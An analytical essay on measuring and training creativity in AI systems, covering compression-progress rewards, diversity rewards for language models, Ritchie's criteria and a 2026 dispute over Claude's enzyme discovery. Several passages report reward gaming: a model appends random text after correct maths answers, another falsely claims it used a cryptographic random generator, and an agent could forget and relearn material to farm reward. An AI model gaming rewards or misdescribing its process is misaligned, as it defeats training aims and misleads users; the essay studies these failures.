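A hypothetical agent illustrates how this deals with noise. It has recorded ten clips of darkness, ten tunes that share a hidden pattern, and ten clips of white noise. The bit counts are invented.

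| | Bits per clip before learning | Bits per clip after learning | Prediction error on the next clip | Bits saved over ten clips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darkness | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tunes | 100 | 20 | 20 | 800 |
| White noise | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |

Rewarding prediction error would lead the agent back to the noise, whereas rewarding compression progress leads it to the tunes, because darkness and noise give no reward. The full calculation also subtracts the size of the model, so if the pattern takes 30 bits to describe, the reward is 770. Once the agent has learned the pattern, the tunes give no more reward and it has to find something else. Schmidhuber compares this to choosing a song, where a listener wants neither the one they have just heard ten times nor one too strange to follow.

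Schmidhuber (2010), in *Formal Theory of Fun and Creativity*, makes an agent creative by combining two modules. One learns to predict or compress data, and the other receives a reward when the first improves. This reward favours inventing things that the first module cannot yet predict or compress but can easily learn to.

This account explains elegantly why people get bored, but it defines value narrowly. An agent that memorised the regularities of a bus timetable would get as much reward as one that discovered a law of physics, if it saved as many bits. Schmidhuber explicitly leaves out other sources of pleasure, such as a song that reminds someone of their first kiss.

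The agent also can't know how much progress it will make until it has learned. Herrmann and Schmidhuber think this makes the reward insufficient for choosing what to create, and ask whether past progress can predict future progress. They prove that the chance of another improvement falls exponentially with the time since the last one, and find the same trend in experiments with three simple models of computation. An agent could therefore abandon subjects that have stopped yielding progress. But the result describes what happens on average, and an agent that followed it strictly would give up on any problem whose solution comes only after a long wait.

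### Paying for progress without inviting cheating

An agent can cheat a progress reward that adds points for improvements but subtracts none for setbacks. If its error goes from 10 to 6, back up to 9 and down to 6 again, counting only the improvements gives 4 + 3 = 7, and the agent could earn 3 more each time it forgot and relearned the same thing. Counting the setback as well gives 4 − 3 + 3 = 4, which is the difference between the first and last errors.

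*Signed Compression Progress on a Sealed Audit is Goodhart-Resistant* (2026) derives a guarantee from this arithmetic. If a fixed, hidden test measures the error and setbacks count against the agent, its total reward always equals its overall improvement on the test, so it can't keep gaining reward without improving. With a finite test, the total can exceed the true improvement by a limited amount. In the experiments, that amount roughly halved when the test was four times as large.

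The test has to stay hidden. An attacker who could query the same test repeatedly learned enough from the scores alone to exploit it. Rounding the scores or drawing a fresh sample each time kept the exploitation within the limit.

This guarantee applies to prediction and would be harder to use for creativity. Someone has to choose the hidden test in advance, so an agent that discovered something important that the test didn't cover would get no reward for it.

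### Unfamiliar but memorable

*Seeking the Unfamiliar but Memorable* applies the idea of learning progress to single pictures. A generator called the Creator proposes a picture. A predictive model called the Appraiser starts with an error of L₀ on that picture, takes a few learning steps on it, and ends with an error of L_T. The reward is the improvement:

R = L₀ − L_T

The method is a form of meta-learning, because the Creator adjusts its picture by calculating how each change would affect the Appraiser's learning. This is much more efficient than trying changes at random.

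In an experiment with handwritten digits, this reward was too high for noisy pictures. Their initial error is so large that the Appraiser can reduce it considerably without learning any real structure. Mengye Ren, who developed the method, therefore multiplied the reward by two "gates". The first, exp(−(L₀ − μ)²/2σ²), is largest when the initial error is near a target μ. The second, exp(−L_T/τ), is largest when the final error is low. The invented figures below use μ = 0.10, σ = 0.05 and τ = 0.05.

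| | L₀ | L_T | Reward without gates | Reward with gates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar digit | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.002 |
| New but structured character | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.054 |
| Noise | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.12 | almost 0 |

The gates solve the problem, but they require the builder to decide in advance, by setting μ, how unfamiliar a creative picture should be.

Learnability does seem to capture something that unfamiliarity alone doesn't. Korean characters and digits blended with noise had similar initial errors (L₀), so the gate on L₀ couldn't separate them, but the Appraiser improved much more on the Korean characters. Ren also reports a rank correlation of 0.89 between the improvement and the gated reward, but this is weaker evidence because the improvement is a factor in that reward.

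For natural images, the Creator was the image generator Stable Diffusion and the Appraiser was CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a text. CLIP could adapt only through a small add-on, whose capacity depends on a setting called its rank. Given the prompt "a photo of a lion", the system produced a lion made of autumn leaves. At higher ranks, pictures differed more from the generator's usual output, and fewer of them matched the prompt.

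| Method | Pictures that fit the prompt | Distance of those pictures from usual output |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 96% | 0.11 |
| Learnability reward, rank 4 | 62% | 0.41 |
| Learnability reward, rank 8 | 27% | 0.53 |
| Learnability reward, rank 32 | 7% | 0.66 |
| Loose prompt guidance | 64% | 0.47 |
| Very loose prompt guidance | 17% | 0.66 |

The last two rows come from a much simpler method that makes the generator follow the prompt less closely. It did at least as well as the learnability reward on these two measures. Ren describes the pictures made with loose guidance as blurry and desaturated, which neither measure would detect, but no human judges compared the methods.

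The Appraiser also scores each picture without any record of earlier ones, so the hundredth copy of the autumn-leaf lion would get the same score as the first. As future work, Ren suggests giving the Appraiser a memory.

### Combining novelty with value

None of these rewards includes what an audience wants, so a builder might score novelty and value separately and combine them. The method of combination affects how works rank. Suppose a piece of near-noise scores 1.0 for novelty and 0.1 for value, while a competent variation on a known work scores 0.3 for novelty and 0.8 for value. Adding the scores gives both pieces 1.1, but multiplying them gives the near-noise 0.10 and the variation 0.24.

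| Score | Near-noise | Variation |
|---|---|---|
| N + V | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 2N + V | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| N × V | 0.10 | 0.24 |
| N² × V | 0.10 | 0.072 |
| N × (V + 0.5) | 0.60 | 0.39 |
| N × V, or 0 if V is below 0.5 | 0 | 0.24 |

(N here is novelty, not the acceptability rule.) The sums are equal, and doubling the weight on novelty gives the noise the higher score. Multiplying instead gives the variation the higher score, because a very low value greatly reduces the product.

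But a product doesn't always reject noise. Squaring novelty, which is the way to give it more weight in a product, ranks the noise first again. So does adding 0.5 to both values, which wouldn't change the ranking under a sum. A product is therefore only safe if a value of zero means worthless, and the models used to score quality in practice often have no meaningful zero. The last rule in the table, which gives no credit below a minimum value, is the most reliable protection.

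*Towards Defining, Measuring, and Leveraging Creativity in AI Applications* adds surprise and gives each factor an exponent that depends on the domain:

C = N^α × V^β × S^γ

Jingyi Yang and Alexander Tuzhilin, who proposed the formula, reject sums because an object could then count as creative on value alone. They illustrate the need for surprise using a keyboard with the usual structure but a new arrangement of letters. It is new and may be useful, but they say it isn't surprising, because everyone knows the letters can be rearranged.

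Surprisal, one of their own measures of surprise, leads to a different result. If all arrangements of 26 letters are equally likely, each one has a surprisal of about 88 bits. Any outcome has high surprisal when it is one of many equally likely outcomes, so an agent could score highly by choosing an arrangement at random.

They tested the formula on 639 chess moves, using experts' comments to label each move as creative or not. The best version ranked a creative move above an uncreative one about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. One possible reason for the modest result is that they used a chess engine's evaluation directly as the measure of value. That evaluation is positive when White is more likely to win and negative when Black is, so a strong move by Black could lower the score.

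They also tested the formula on 1,862 paintings by Käthe Kollwitz, Renoir and Picasso. They measured value by the highest auction price and took the creativity labels from language models' comments. The formula's predictions were close to the labels, but most paintings had been labelled creative, so predicting a similar high score for every painting would also have been close. The basic formula's average error was 0.0287 with all three methods of representing the paintings. Novelty and surprise depend on the representation, so they probably had little effect on the predictions.

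Auction price would be a particularly poor objective for a generator. Much of a Picasso's price comes from the artist's name, so an agent trained to raise the price might learn to imitate famous painters, which is close to the opposite of creativity.

### Training language models for variety

Many experiments in 2025 and 2026 trained language models on combined scores, often with a method called GRPO. In GRPO, the model writes a group of answers to each prompt, and training makes those that scored above the group's average more likely and the rest less likely.

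Training a model to maximise a score that measures only quality tends to sharply reduce the variety of its answers. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that when a small Llama model was trained this way, its average number of distinct answers on NoveltyBench, a set of open-ended prompts, fell from 5.3 to 2.1.

Their alternative, DARLING, uses a classifier to group answers by meaning. It multiplies each answer's quality by a diversity score, which is the share of the other answers that mean something different. If a model writes four jokes about programming and two use the same pun on "bug", those two get a diversity score of 2/3 and the others get 1.

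The model trained with DARLING averaged 5.5 distinct answers, slightly more than before training, and its answers also improved. It won 55% of comparisons with a reference model, up from 32% before training, while training for quality alone raised the win rate to 49%. Li and colleagues suggest that variety helped the model explore and so find better answers.

Multiplying quality by diversity mattered less than the worked comparison suggests. When the two were put on the same scale and added instead, the model won 53% of comparisons and gave 5.2 distinct answers. The choice may have made little difference because a trained language model seldom writes anything close to noise.

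Some of the added variety was superficial. When asked to pick a number between 1 and 100, a larger Llama model chose 53 four times. After training with DARLING, it chose 53, 73, 67 and 53, but three of the answers included the claim that it had used a cryptographically strong random number generator. A language model has no such generator built in, so the training appears to have rewarded a varied but false explanation.

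### Training the prompt instead of the answer

*Creative Priming* tries to avoid the creative paradox by rewarding the process rather than the product. It trains one model to write a "primer", a short piece of advice for the prompt, and a second model, which isn't trained, uses the primer to write the answer. For a prompt about arriving in a new era, one primer was to describe a single object that shouldn't exist there, and the answer described an obsidian tablet threaded with glowing metal. Training rewards primers that lead to good, varied answers, so it never directly reinforces an answer.

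The researchers compared this with DARLING and with Diversified GRPO, which multiplies quality by an answer's average distance from the others in its group. They also trained versions with an extra reward for deviation, meaning distance from the original model's answers. Each system was built on the small model Qwen3-8B and wrote 64 answers to each of 100 prompts.

| System | Quality (out of 100) | Distinct answers | Distinct answers that were also novel and good |
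|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 90.5 | 18.1 | not applicable |
| Diversified GRPO | 87.5 | 37.1 | 6.0 |
| Diversified GRPO with deviation | 77.3 | 33.4 | 7.6 |
| DARLING | 93.6 | 20.5 | 1.8 |
| DARLING with deviation | 88.4 | 28.1 | 16.4 |
| Priming without training | 91.7 | 20.0 | 4.5 |
| Priming | 88.2 | 39.5 | 16.1 |
| Priming with deviation | 85.7 | 45.3 | 22.8 |

Every system trained to deviate lost some quality, but priming gained the most variety in exchange. The same primers also worked on four commercial models not used in the training. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the number of distinct answers rose from 2.8 to 28.5, and quality from 90.2 to 94.3.

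This is good evidence that priming is useful, but the comparison favours it. The primed model received 64 different primers for each prompt, while the other systems produced all their variety from a single prompt. Primers written by the models trained with DARLING and Diversified GRPO worked better than an untrained model's, even though neither model had been trained to write primers. Some of priming's advantage probably comes from varying the prompt.

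It is also unclear whether the creative paradox explains the other systems' losses. When the researchers increased Diversified GRPO's group size from eight answers to 64, deviation rose from 25.6 to 33.5, while quality fell from 77.3 to 69.1 and the number of distinct answers fell from 33.4 to 24.5. They take this as evidence that reinforcing successful answers eventually undermines creativity. But Goodhart's law predicts much the same pattern, since the model improved on deviation, which it was trained for, while a separate judge rated its answers lower.

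Priming doesn't stop novelty from running out either. The tests measured novelty against a fixed set of the original model's answers, so a system that gave the same 64 answers every week would keep its score. The researchers suggest measuring each system against a growing record of its own answers, but systems would then be harder to compare because each would have a different record.

### How models game diversity rewards

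The clearest cases of gaming come from mathematics, where it is easy to check only the final answer. When Li and colleagues rewarded unusual four-word sequences instead of different meanings, the model often switched language or added irrelevant reflections. After solving one geometry problem, it wrote about what it had learned and how it would rate the difficulty. Its accuracy on the first attempt was 22.5%, compared with 23.4% after training for correctness alone and 26.9% with DARLING.

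*Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (2025) reports the same trick on school-level maths problems, where a model gave the correct answer and then added random text. When diversity earned credit only in proportion to how closely the response matched the question, the model added random text superficially related to the question. The problem didn't occur when a reward model judged the whole response instead of only the final answer.

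A diversity reward is easy to exploit because diversity is much easier to achieve than correctness. *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* (2025) therefore caps the diversity reward and gives it only to correct solutions. *ExTra* (2026) also rewards novelty only when the answer is correct, so a model gains nothing by failing in many different ways. But a correct answer followed by random text would pass both tests, because they check only whether the answer is correct.

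Open-ended writing has no correct answer to check, so researchers set a minimum quality score instead. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) rewards variety in genre, style, tone and named entities once a story is good enough. A model could presumably earn part of this reward by renaming the characters in the same plot. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) adds penalties for excessive length, the wrong language and stray formatting, which are sensible but address only tricks that someone has already thought of.

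Image generators have similar problems. *GARDO* (2025) increases the reward for pictures that are both good and unlike the others. It multiplies the quality and diversity signals instead of adding them, so their scales don't have to be tuned to keep one from dominating. The design is also meant to stop a model from raising its diversity score by making strange, low-quality pictures.

### Whose standards the agent should follow

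In all these experiments, people chose the reward. Some theorists would say that this prevents the agent from being creative, however good its work is. Ismayilzada and colleagues trace the objection to Ada Lovelace, who thought that a computer could only do what people ordered it to. They also describe the philosopher Berys Gaut's argument that creativity requires agency and intention. Movements of the earth's crust produce valuable and sometimes original diamonds, but we don't call the movements creative. Nor would we call someone creative for knocking over some paint and happening to make a beautiful picture.

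These examples show that producing something new and valuable isn't enough, but they don't show that an agent must choose its own standards. Someone can intend to meet a standard set by somebody else. Bach harmonised hymn tunes in a style he hadn't invented, for churches with their own requirements, and it would be strange to call the results uncreative for that reason.

Herrmann and Schmidhuber offer a more practical argument for independence. They want systems that keep learning without people choosing their tasks, and they doubt that human taste is the right guide, because what helps a person learn may not help a machine, which has different knowledge and learns differently. The same concern applies when researchers ask a language model what is interesting, since it learned human opinions from its training data. This is a good reason to let an agent set its own standards if the aim is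 for it to learn, but a poor one if the aim is to write novels for people.

Schmidhuber chose the rule that rewards an agent for compression progress, but the rule doesn't specify any particular taste, and what the agent finds interesting changes as it learns. The agent comes close to meeting Jennings's conditions for creative autonomy, since it evaluates its own work and its preferences change without instructions. People didn't choose their basic drives either, so it seems more useful to ask which standards an agent can revise than whether they are really its own.

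An agent that can rewrite V could lower its own standards, so some evaluation has to remain outside its control. For prediction, a hidden test could provide that evaluation. For art, a fixed test would impose the designer's taste again, so a changing panel of readers or viewers might work better. The agent could develop tastes that the panel didn't share, as long as the panel kept finding some of its work worthwhile.

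A designer would also need to set limits on harm. Ismayilzada and colleagues discuss defining value as effectiveness towards an intended end, even a bad one, so an ingenious instrument of torture would count as valuable.

Adding safety as another factor in the score wouldn't be enough. Suppose a dangerous invention scores 1.0 for novelty, 1.0 for value and 0.3 for safety, while a harmless variation scores 0.3, 0.8 and 1.0. Multiplying the factors gives the dangerous invention the higher score, 0.30 against 0.24. A firm limit would exclude it before scoring. In the CSF, the designer could remove such artefacts from P, the set of concepts possible for the system, and make sure that the agent's search for new rules could never put them back.

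## Judging creativity from a system's output

A training reward reflects its builder's own decision about what counts as success, so other people can't use it to judge whether the finished program is creative. Ritchie's 2007 criteria were meant for people who didn't build the program. Applying them requires ratings of the program's output and a list of the examples that guided its design, but no knowledge of how the program works inside.

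Boden takes the opposite view, that we should consider the underlying process when judging a person or a program. This fits Boden's scheme, since exploring a space and transforming it are processes. Besides the worry about circularity, Ritchie objects that internal and external evidence can conflict. Suppose we count rewriting one's own rules as a mark of creativity, and a program does this but produces only dull jokes. We would need some way to weigh the rewriting against the dullness, and nobody has proposed a convincing one. Simon Colton suggested that a program that gets good results by a simple process is more creative than one that gets them by a laborious one. Ritchie asks whether simplicity should only break ties between programs with equally good output or could outweigh better output.

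Ritchie concedes that a method, if we know it, can itself be judged as an artefact. For example, if an artist devises an original way of making a sculpture and hires technicians to carry it out, the artist's creation is the method.

We sometimes judge people by more than their work. When listeners suspect a songwriter of copying, for example, they ask which songs the writer had heard. Ritchie's framework also allows for this question, but does so by including a fact about the program's origins that nobody could learn from its output.

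### Two ratings and two sets

The criteria apply to programs that make things like jokes, poems or melodies. The kind of artefact must exist before the program does and have a huge number of possible examples, and people must be able to judge how clearly something belongs to that kind and how good it is.

Judges give each output a typicality rating and a value rating, both from 0 to 1. For the riddle program JAPE, judges said whether each item was a joke and how funny it was. These ratings resemble N and V in Ritchie's version of the Creative Systems Framework, except that they come from people outside the system.

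The result set, R, contains everything the program produced in the runs under study. The inspiring set, I, contains the known artefacts that guided the program's construction. These might be all the examples the designer knew, the ones the program was supposed to reproduce, or those in a database it works from.

Ritchie doesn't have judges rate novelty directly, because he is interested in P-creativity, which concerns what is new to the system itself, and people asked about originality would compare a joke with every joke they had ever heard. He instead treats novelty as either being untypical of a kind or being absent from the inspiring set, I.

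### The 18 criteria

The analyst chooses a minimum rating for "typical", a maximum for "untypical" and a minimum for "good". Items rated between the first two thresholds count as neither typical nor untypical. Ritchie groups the criteria by what they test. In the criteria below, "new" means outside the inspiring set.

| What they test | Criteria | What they measure |
|---|---|---|
| Basic success | 1, 2, 9 | Average typicality; share of results that are typical; share of I that the program reproduced |
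| Quality of any kind | 3, 4 | Average value; share of results that are good |
| Conventional skill | 5 | Share of typical results that are good |
| Unconventional skill | 6, 7, 8a | Good untypical results as a share of all results, of untypical results and of good results |
| Avoiding replication | 10a | Share of results that are new |
| Basic success among new results | 11, 13, 15 | Average typicality of new results; typical new results as a share of all results and of new results |
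| Quality among new results | 12, 14, 16 | Average value of new results; good new results as a share of all results and of new results |
| Conventional skill among new results | 17 | Share of new results that are good and typical |
| Unconventional skill among new results | 18 | Share of new results that are good and untypical |

The letter "a" marks a revision. The original criteria 8 and 10 could exceed 1, and sometimes required dividing by zero.

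Suppose a joke generator has an inspiring set of 10 jokes and produces 20, 4 of them copied from that set. Of the 16 new jokes, 8 are typical (4 of them good), 6 are untypical (3 of them good), and 2 are in between (neither of them good). Vertical bars stand for the number of items in a set, and R − I is the set of new results.

| Criterion | Formula | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | \|I ∩ R\| / \|I\| | 4/10 = 0.4 |
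| 10a | 1 − \|I ∩ R\| / \|R\| | 1 − 4/20 = 0.8 |
| 13 | \|typical items in R − I\| / \|R\| | 8/20 = 0.4 |
| 14 | \|good items in R − I\| / \|R\| | 7/20 = 0.35 |
| 17 | \|good, typical items in R − I\| / \|R − I\| | 4/16 = 0.25 |
| 18 | \|good, untypical items in R − I\| / \|R − I\| | 3/16 ≈ 0.19 |

Copying known work raises a program's score on criterion 9 and lowers it on 10a. Ritchie included criterion 9 because reproducing known work can be an achievement for a program. AM, a mathematical discovery program from the 1970s, would have been worth building even if it had only shown a mechanical way to reach concepts that mathematicians already had.

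Copies do not affect scores on criteria 17 and 18. If the generator had also reproduced the other six inspiring jokes, neither score would change, but its score on criterion 14 would fall from 0.35 to 0.27. Anyone who uses 17 or 18 should therefore report 10a as well.

Ritchie originally stated each criterion as a test that a program passes if its score exceeds a threshold, θ. If θ is 0.2, the generator passes criterion 17 but fails 18, so we would call it skilled but conventional. If θ is 0.15, it passes both. There is no obvious reason to prefer either number. With so few jokes, a single verdict can matter as much as the threshold. If the judges had liked one more of the untypical jokes, the generator would have scored 0.25 on criterion 18 and passed at either threshold.

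Ritchie later thought it might be better to drop θ and report the scores as a profile. Adding the scores up would make no sense, since some criteria reward typical work and others reward untypical work. Ritchie intended researchers to pick the criteria that matched what they meant by creativity, and was unhappy that people used the list as a checklist.

The profile also doesn't measure repetition, because R is a set and contains each joke only once. Ritchie suggests recording how often each item appears, or comparing the results of separate runs.

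### Testing for fine-tuning

A designer can make a program look impressive by giving it exactly the knowledge it needs to produce famous results. In 2001, Colton, Alison Pease and Ritchie devised a test for this. The tester removes some of the knowledge, runs the program again and compares the good outputs from the two runs. The knowledge is useful if some good outputs disappear and no others replace them, irrelevant if nothing changes, and destructive if removing it only adds good outputs.

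Knowledge counts as fine-tuned if removing it loses some good artefacts from the inspiring set but no new ones. Where new ones disappear too, the degree of fine-tuning is

ft = good inspiring artefacts lost / good new artefacts lost

Suppose the joke generator draws on three word lists, each joke depends on only one list, and the four copied jokes are all good. It then has 11 good jokes to lose.

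| Lists removed | Copied jokes lost | New jokes lost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | fine-tuned |
| B | 2 | 1 | ft = 2 |
| C | 0 | 6 | ft = 0 |
| A and B | 4 | 1 | ft = 4 |
| A, B and C | 4 | 7 | ft ≈ 0.57 |

Colton, Pease and Ritchie say a program is fine-tuned to some extent if any of its knowledge is fine-tuned or if the highest ft exceeds 1. This generator meets both conditions, although list C alone gives it six good new jokes. The test works better for finding suspicious parts of a program than for judging the whole program.

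Testing a program by removing its lists can also take many runs. Three lists can be removed in seven combinations, but 30 would allow more than a billion. If the program makes random choices, the tester has to repeat every run to make sure that a joke disappeared because of the missing list and not by chance.

### What happened when researchers used the criteria

Ritchie reviews four programs to which other researchers applied the original 14 criteria. One was WASP, Pablo Gervás's generator of Spanish verse. Its inspiring set was a single sixteenth-century sonnet. Volunteers rated 168 of its attempts at four-line stanzas for syntax and aesthetic quality. Gervás combined the syntax rating with the number of lines to measure typicality, and tried several thresholds.

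| Threshold for typical and good | Typical | Good | Good among the typical |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 54% | 24% | 36% |
| 0.5 | 88% | 50% | 57% |
| 0.3 | 89% | 68% | 77% |

So whether most of the stanzas counted as good or bad depended on the threshold. None of them reproduced the inspiring set, because a four-line stanza can't be identical to a whole sonnet. Criteria 11 to 14 therefore repeated the scores for criteria 1 to 4.

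Divago, a program that blends concepts such as "horse" and "bird", received a perfect average score for value when it invented creatures. But the score measured how well each creature met the goal of the program's own search. It therefore shows that the search worked, but is little evidence that anyone would want the creatures. The researchers also measured typicality as closeness to the inspiring set, although Ritchie had treated the two as separate.

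The results for Dupond, which paraphrases sentences by replacing words, depended heavily on how value was rated. In one version, half of the paraphrases counted as good when judged on keeping the original meaning, but only 5% did when judged on being easier to understand.

Haenen and Rauchas's evaluation of a melody generator shows how much the choice of threshold can affect the result. They had people rate its 21 melodies, each based on one famous tune. Sixteen passed a quality threshold of 0.5, the middle of the scale, but only eight passed one set at the average rating for melodies by human composers. Ritchie recommends setting thresholds from human work in this way, which seems much better than choosing 0.5 arbitrarily. Haenen and Rauchas also concluded that the program could write creative melodies, but they based this on a single melody that was both untypical and good, which is weak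 evidence.

Researchers have also used creativity evaluation methods to measure something other than creativity. In *Creativity vs quality*, Jordanous (2018) reports that 18 papers in the 2011 survey applied such a method. Ten used it to measure creativity, six adapted it to measure quality, and two used methods that supposedly measured creativity but actually measured quality. Jordanous also describes a "creativity metric" for a program that harmonises music. The metric tested how closely the output resembled the program's knowledge base, so a program that copied its examples would score very well.

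### Near-copies

Gervás noticed that WASP could never count as fine-tuned, because under the test only exact copies count as replications. A stanza that differed from the original by one word would count as new. Ritchie's remedy is to choose a measure of distance and treat anything within distance d of an inspiring item as a replication.

This could change a program's profile considerably. Suppose five of the joke generator's eight typical new jokes, including three of the good ones, are inspiring jokes with the names changed. If we count these five as replications, 11 new jokes remain. The score on criterion 17 falls from 0.25 to 1/11, or 0.09, and the score on criterion 18 rises from 0.19 to 3/11, or 0.27. With θ at 0.2, a generator that had seemed conventional now passes only the test for unconventional skill.

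The remedy needs a small change for criterion 9, because Ritchie would count all the outputs near the inspiring set and divide by the size of that set. With ten inspiring jokes, a generator that produced fifteen variations on one of them would score 1.5, as if it had reproduced more jokes than the set contains. Counting the inspiring jokes that have a near-copy among the outputs would be better.

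### When the inspiring set is a training corpus

Ritchie warned that the inspiring set would be hard to define if the designer knew a wide variety of examples. For a language model, the set includes an enormous body of text that no designer has read. Pease and colleagues had proposed separating the items a designer knows from those the designer knows to have influenced the program, but nobody has either list for a trained model.

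The criteria then fail in several ways. Suppose the training data contains a million jokes and the model tells 20, all copied. Its score on criterion 9 is 0.00002, about the same as if it had copied none. Criterion 10a detects exact copies, but if the model changes one word in each joke, its score on that criterion rises from 0 to 1. All 20 jokes would then count as new under criteria 17 and 18, and the inspiring set would no longer affect the result.

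Measuring distance works less well with a large inspiring set than with ten jokes, because more of the possible jokes lie close to something in the set. A value of d that worked for ten jokes might class almost every joke as a copy. The fine-tuning test is also impractical, since removing knowledge would require retraining the model without some of its data, once for every combination of data removed.

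Most developers also keep their training data private, so an outsider who finds an output suspiciously similar to an existing work can't check whether the model was trained on that work.

### The dispute over an enzyme system

In September 2026 this problem became a public argument. Anthropic announced in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) that its model Claude had "autonomously discovered" an enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. The system, which Anthropic named ART, combines a reverse transcriptase (an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA), a partner gene and a long row of repeated DNA. The repeats resemble those of CRISPR, the bacterial system behind a widely used gene-editing tool.

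*Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (Recul, 2026) describes a 21-hour effort by about 950 Claude agents. They collected more than 200,000 reverse transcriptases, narrowed them to 3,500 candidate systems and wrote reports on 20. Earlier studies had already identified the enzyme, but Anthropic claimed that Claude appeared to be the first to notice the repeats and the partner.

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his team had made the finding first. He told CNN that his unpublished doctoral work contained "essentially the same finding". The team had used Claude to write code and draft manuscripts, and had shared unpublished information with it.

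*Un biólogo español también sospecha que la IA le ha robado* (Martínez Ron, 2026) reports Mestre's claim that he described the system in 2022. But in Mestre's account to the New York Times, summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's Wet Lab and the Disputed Claude Enzyme Claim* (2026), he first came across the enzymes in 2022, and the team had known about the repeats for more than a year. Since the enzymes were not new, the later date, when the team learned of the repeats, is the one that matters for Anthropic's claim, and it still comes before the search.

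Mestre worried that Anthropic had used his team's information to train later models. Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication on ART, that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts, and that its molecular biology team had no access to them. Mestre doesn't allege that the company took his work deliberately, and says he can't demonstrate it. He thinks it's more plausible that the search relied on more prior knowledge and human direction than Anthropic suggested.

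In Ritchie's terms, the two sides disagree about what belongs in the inspiring set. If it includes Mestre's drafts, the finding is a replication. If it doesn't, and Mestre's team saw the repeats first, the finding can still be P-creative for Claude but not H-creative. Mestre could therefore be right about priority while Anthropic is right about the training data. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes, told the New York Times that "many of us know about these systems". His comment makes an independent rediscovery more believable, but it also weakens the claim that nobody had noticed the system before.

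Anthropic's best evidence is about how the agents reached their result. *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, reports that transcripts of the agents' work show Claude reading the DNA directly and recognising the odd repeats. It also traces this recognition to signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA. This is good evidence that the agent found the repeats in the data instead of reciting a description of them, but it doesn't rule out that earlier training made the agent more likely to look in the right place.

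The human contribution is less clear. Bot Mutiny notes that the technical report divides the work into a search without human intervention and a later analysis directed by the human authors. This division fits Anthropic's account of the search, but "Claude-led" describes the whole project better than "autonomous".

The fine-tuning test suggests a way to settle the question about training, which is to check whether a model that had never learned from Mestre's conversations would still find the repeats. If Anthropic's denial is accurate, Anthropic has already run this experiment, and the conversations were irrelevant. An outside auditor could check the denial by searching the training data for the team's files or for "jumbotrons", the team's private nickname for the enzymes. To test Mestre's preferred explanation, the auditor would have to read the instructions the agents received.

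Even then, nobody could apply criteria 17 and 18, because they require a value rating and what ART does is unknown. *Media Monitor* (2026) summarises an MIT Technology Review article in which the biologist Lucas Harrington argues that finding a strange cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and that the real discovery is working out its function. Feng Zhang, a pioneer of CRISPR, called the finding "genuinely intriguing". That is a reason to study it further, but it doesn't yet establish the finding's value.

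### Measuring novelty against training data

When researchers can search the training data, they usually look for matching sequences of words. One measure, L-uniqueness, is the share of a text's words that aren't part of any L-word sequence found in the reference texts. *One Model, Many Modes* averages it over every L from 5 to 12, but compares responses with a pool of other responses instead of a training corpus.

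Suppose a 20-word joke shares a run of exactly eight words with an older joke. When the minimum match length L is between 5 and 8, those eight words count as copied, so the joke scores 12/20, or 0.6. When L is between 9 and 12, nothing matches and the joke scores 1. Its average score is 0.8. If a model instead copies a whole 20-word joke but changes every fifth word, no run of five words matches, so the copy scores 1 even though 16 of its 20 words are the same.

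*Death of the Novel(ty)* doesn't fix the sequence length in advance. It estimates each word's probability from the longest matching sequence in the corpus, and treats improbable wording as novel. The main study covers only models whose training data is known, such as the open OLMo models, because the measure can't be accurate without it. An outsider therefore couldn't use the measure to check Claude, whose training data isn't public.

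Nonsense will also score well on any measure of wording. *LLM generation novelty through the lens of semantic similarity* (2025) describes an earlier remedy by Padmakumar and colleagues, which is to take the harmonic mean of novelty and quality. Like the product of the two, this mean is low whenever either one is low. Criterion 14 is similar, since it counts only results that are both new and good.

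*LLM generation novelty through the lens of semantic similarity* compares the meaning of a text with that of the training data. This should catch the joke with every fifth word changed. But it wouldn't have settled the enzyme dispute, because two accurate descriptions of the same repeats will be similar in meaning whether or not one came from the other.

Other measures don't compare output with the training data. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) compares a model's hypotheses with the puzzle and background text in its prompt, for example by counting shared pairs of words. This tests whether the model added anything to what it was given. A hypothesis that the model reproduced from a published paper would still count as new if the prompt didn't contain it.

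When developers have trained a model further on a narrow set of examples, that set may be the best place to look for the sources of its output. *Did AI synthesize novel viruses?* (eukaryote, 2026), a post by a blogger with academic training in bacteriophages, the viruses that infect bacteria, disputes the novelty of phage genomes that Samuel King and colleagues generated with a genome model. The post compares the work to training a language model on 15,000 poems, including 134 copies of *The Rime of the Ancient Mariner*, and then giving it the poem's opening line. The output would depend far more on those copies and that line than on the rest of the internet.

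Treating the narrow set and the prompt as the inspiring set makes Ritchie's criteria usable again, because both are small enough to search. Someone still has to decide how different a genome must be to no longer count as a copy. Counting changed letters may not be enough, since a few changes can affect which bacteria a virus infects, while many others have no effect.

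## Judging the system's own contribution and choosing an evaluation method

Suppose two poetry programs print the same poem. One wrote a thousand drafts and picked the best itself, while the other wrote a thousand drafts and its programmer picked one. Both programs get the same credit for the poem under Ritchie's criteria, which apply only to the output. We need to know how the poem was produced to tell how much of the creative work each program did.

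### The creative tripod

In 2008 Simon Colton proposed judging a program's creativity by three qualities, which he compared to the legs of a tripod because all three are needed. Skill is the ability to make things of the right kind, appreciation is the ability to tell good ones from bad ones, and imagination is the ability to go beyond what the program was given.

The program that changes one word in a template shows no appreciation, since its programmer chooses which poems to publish. It shows little skill or imagination either, because a human wrote 19 of the 20 words. If the programmer added a rule that rejected lines with the wrong rhythm, the program would show some appreciation, although we might reasonably credit the programmer for the rule.

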